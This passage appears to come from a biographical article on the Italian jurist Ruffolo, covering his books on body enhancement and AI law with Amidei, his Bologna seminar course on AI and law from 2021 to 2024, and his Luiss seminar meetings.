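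In their joint chapters of 2020 and 2021, Ruffolo and Amidei examine whether the freedom to decide about one's own body includes a "right to enhance oneself", meaning to use technology to gain abilities beyond the normal. Article 5 of the Civil Code forbids people to dispose of their bodies in ways that permanently reduce their physical integrity, but its drafters had no reason to consider someone who replaces a healthy arm with a stronger artificial one. Ruffolo and Amidei consider the article alongside the constitutional rights to health and personal liberty. They use the military as a test case, since a soldier may find it hard to refuse an implant.

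They look for the limits of such a right mainly in other people's interests. A heritable change affects descendants who never consented to it. Expensive enhancements could also create a new form of inequality, so they consider a right of equal access. This would go much further than freedom from interference, because someone would have to pay for it.

Ruffolo and Amidei's most substantial joint work is the two-volume *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("AI law"), published by Luiss University Press. They wrote it themselves rather than editing other people's chapters. *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale. Vol. 1* (Ruffolo and Amidei, 2024) covers civil and criminal liability, electronic personality, contracts and driverless vehicles. It came out on 4 October 2024, about two months after the AI Act entered into force, so they could deal with the final Act and not just a draft. Readers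 can use each volume separately.

Luiss presented the books in Rome on 13 March 2025. Luiss' *Intelligenza artificiale tra diritto e mercato* (2025) lists six speakers, including Paola Severino, president of the Luiss law school, and Uricchio. All six had already written for one of Ruffolo's books or spoken in his Bologna course, so the event is weak evidence of how the work was received outside his circle. Luiss' *Artificial intelligence* places the volumes in the series "Le regole dell'innovazione" ("The rules of innovation").

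### The seminar course at Bologna

Ruffolo directs a course on AI and law that Bologna's law school ran with the local bar association. Each edition from 2021 to 2024 had twelve two-hour sessions, which law students and practising lawyers could attend in person or online. Students could earn three credits, and lawyers could count the sessions towards their compulsory training.

| Edition | Dates | Subjects that it introduced or expanded | Sessions with Ruffolo as speaker |
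|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 October to 22 December | Liability, medical devices, platforms, decisions by courts and public bodies | 4 |
| 2022 | 27 September to 20 December | Drones, financial technology, disinformation, press freedom online | 5 |
| 2023 | 3 October to 19 December | ChatGPT, deepfakes, the metaverse, class actions | 4 |
| 2024 | 1 October to 17 December | Data as property, copyright in training material, crypto-assets | 6 |

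The Università di Bologna's *Intelligenza Artificiale e Diritto* (2021) devoted most of its sessions to some form of liability, including one on whether a machine can commit a crime. Students had to attend at least two thirds of the course and pass a final test. The programme from the Università di Bologna (2022) required only five sessions and an oral exam, and gave a third of the course to online platforms, when the EU had just adopted new laws on digital services and digital markets.

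ChatGPT came out a few weeks before the end of the 2022 course. The next edition included a session on generative AI, with ChatGPT as the case study (Università di Bologna, 2023). Ruffolo was among the speakers at the final session, which covered individual, class and representative actions. Both that session and the last part of his main chapter in the 2020 treatise, on class actions over AI, connect to his earlier work on consumers.

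Two sessions of the Università di Bologna's *Ciclo di seminari 2024* covered copyright, the first in works used to train AI systems and the second in what the systems produce. The first session brought together Capparelli of Google and the director general of SIAE, which collects royalties for Italian authors, so students could hear from organisations with opposing interests. Other sessions that year covered health care, automated contracts and freedom of expression.

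Speakers across the four editions included judges, officials from the data protection and communications authorities, doctors, computer scientists, and employees of Uber, Johnson & Johnson, Mediaset and Meta. None of the programmes lists anyone from a consumer association or a trade union. This is surprising for a course directed by a consumer lawyer, particularly in the 2024 session on consumer protection on platforms, where a Meta policy manager spoke alongside five academics.

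It is unclear whether the course ran in 2025 or 2026. The latest notice on Ruffolo's University of Bologna page is from October 2024.

### The Luiss seminar and recent events

Ruffolo also leads a permanent seminar, "Intelligent Machines and Law", for the law department at Luiss. The university's announcements of the fourth, fifth and sixth meetings are undated. They describe him in English as "Professor Emeritus", but the Bologna programmes call him a former full professor, though they use the Italian equivalent of "Professor Emeritus" for other retired professors.

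According to Luiss' *Machine Morality*, the fourth meeting was about the personality and responsibility of AI. Ruffolo chaired it and spoke alongside Sartor and Nicola Lettieri of the National Research Council.

Luiss' *Could Machines Collude?* covers the fifth meeting, on competition. EU law forbids competitors to agree on prices. But if two petrol stations use software that learns from the market, each program may learn not to undercut the other because its station earns more that way. Drivers then pay more, although nobody has made an agreement. Pietro Manzini had examined this problem in the 2021 lectures, where he distinguished between software that carries out an agreement, software that sends signals to competitors, and software that learns by itself to keep prices high. An official from the Italian competition authority was among the speakers at Luiss.

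The sixth meeting, Luiss' *Can machines make decisions?*, was again about judges and algorithms. The speakers included Alessandro Pajno, a former president of the Council of State, and an official from the data protection authority. Ruffolo chaired this meeting too, but Luiss does not list him as a speaker.

In February 2024, Ruffolo spoke at a seminar in Bologna with jurists from several countries, and his paper on whether AI liability needs new rules appeared in English in the proceedings. The most recent event linked to his work is a colloquium that a Bologna law review announced in May 2026.
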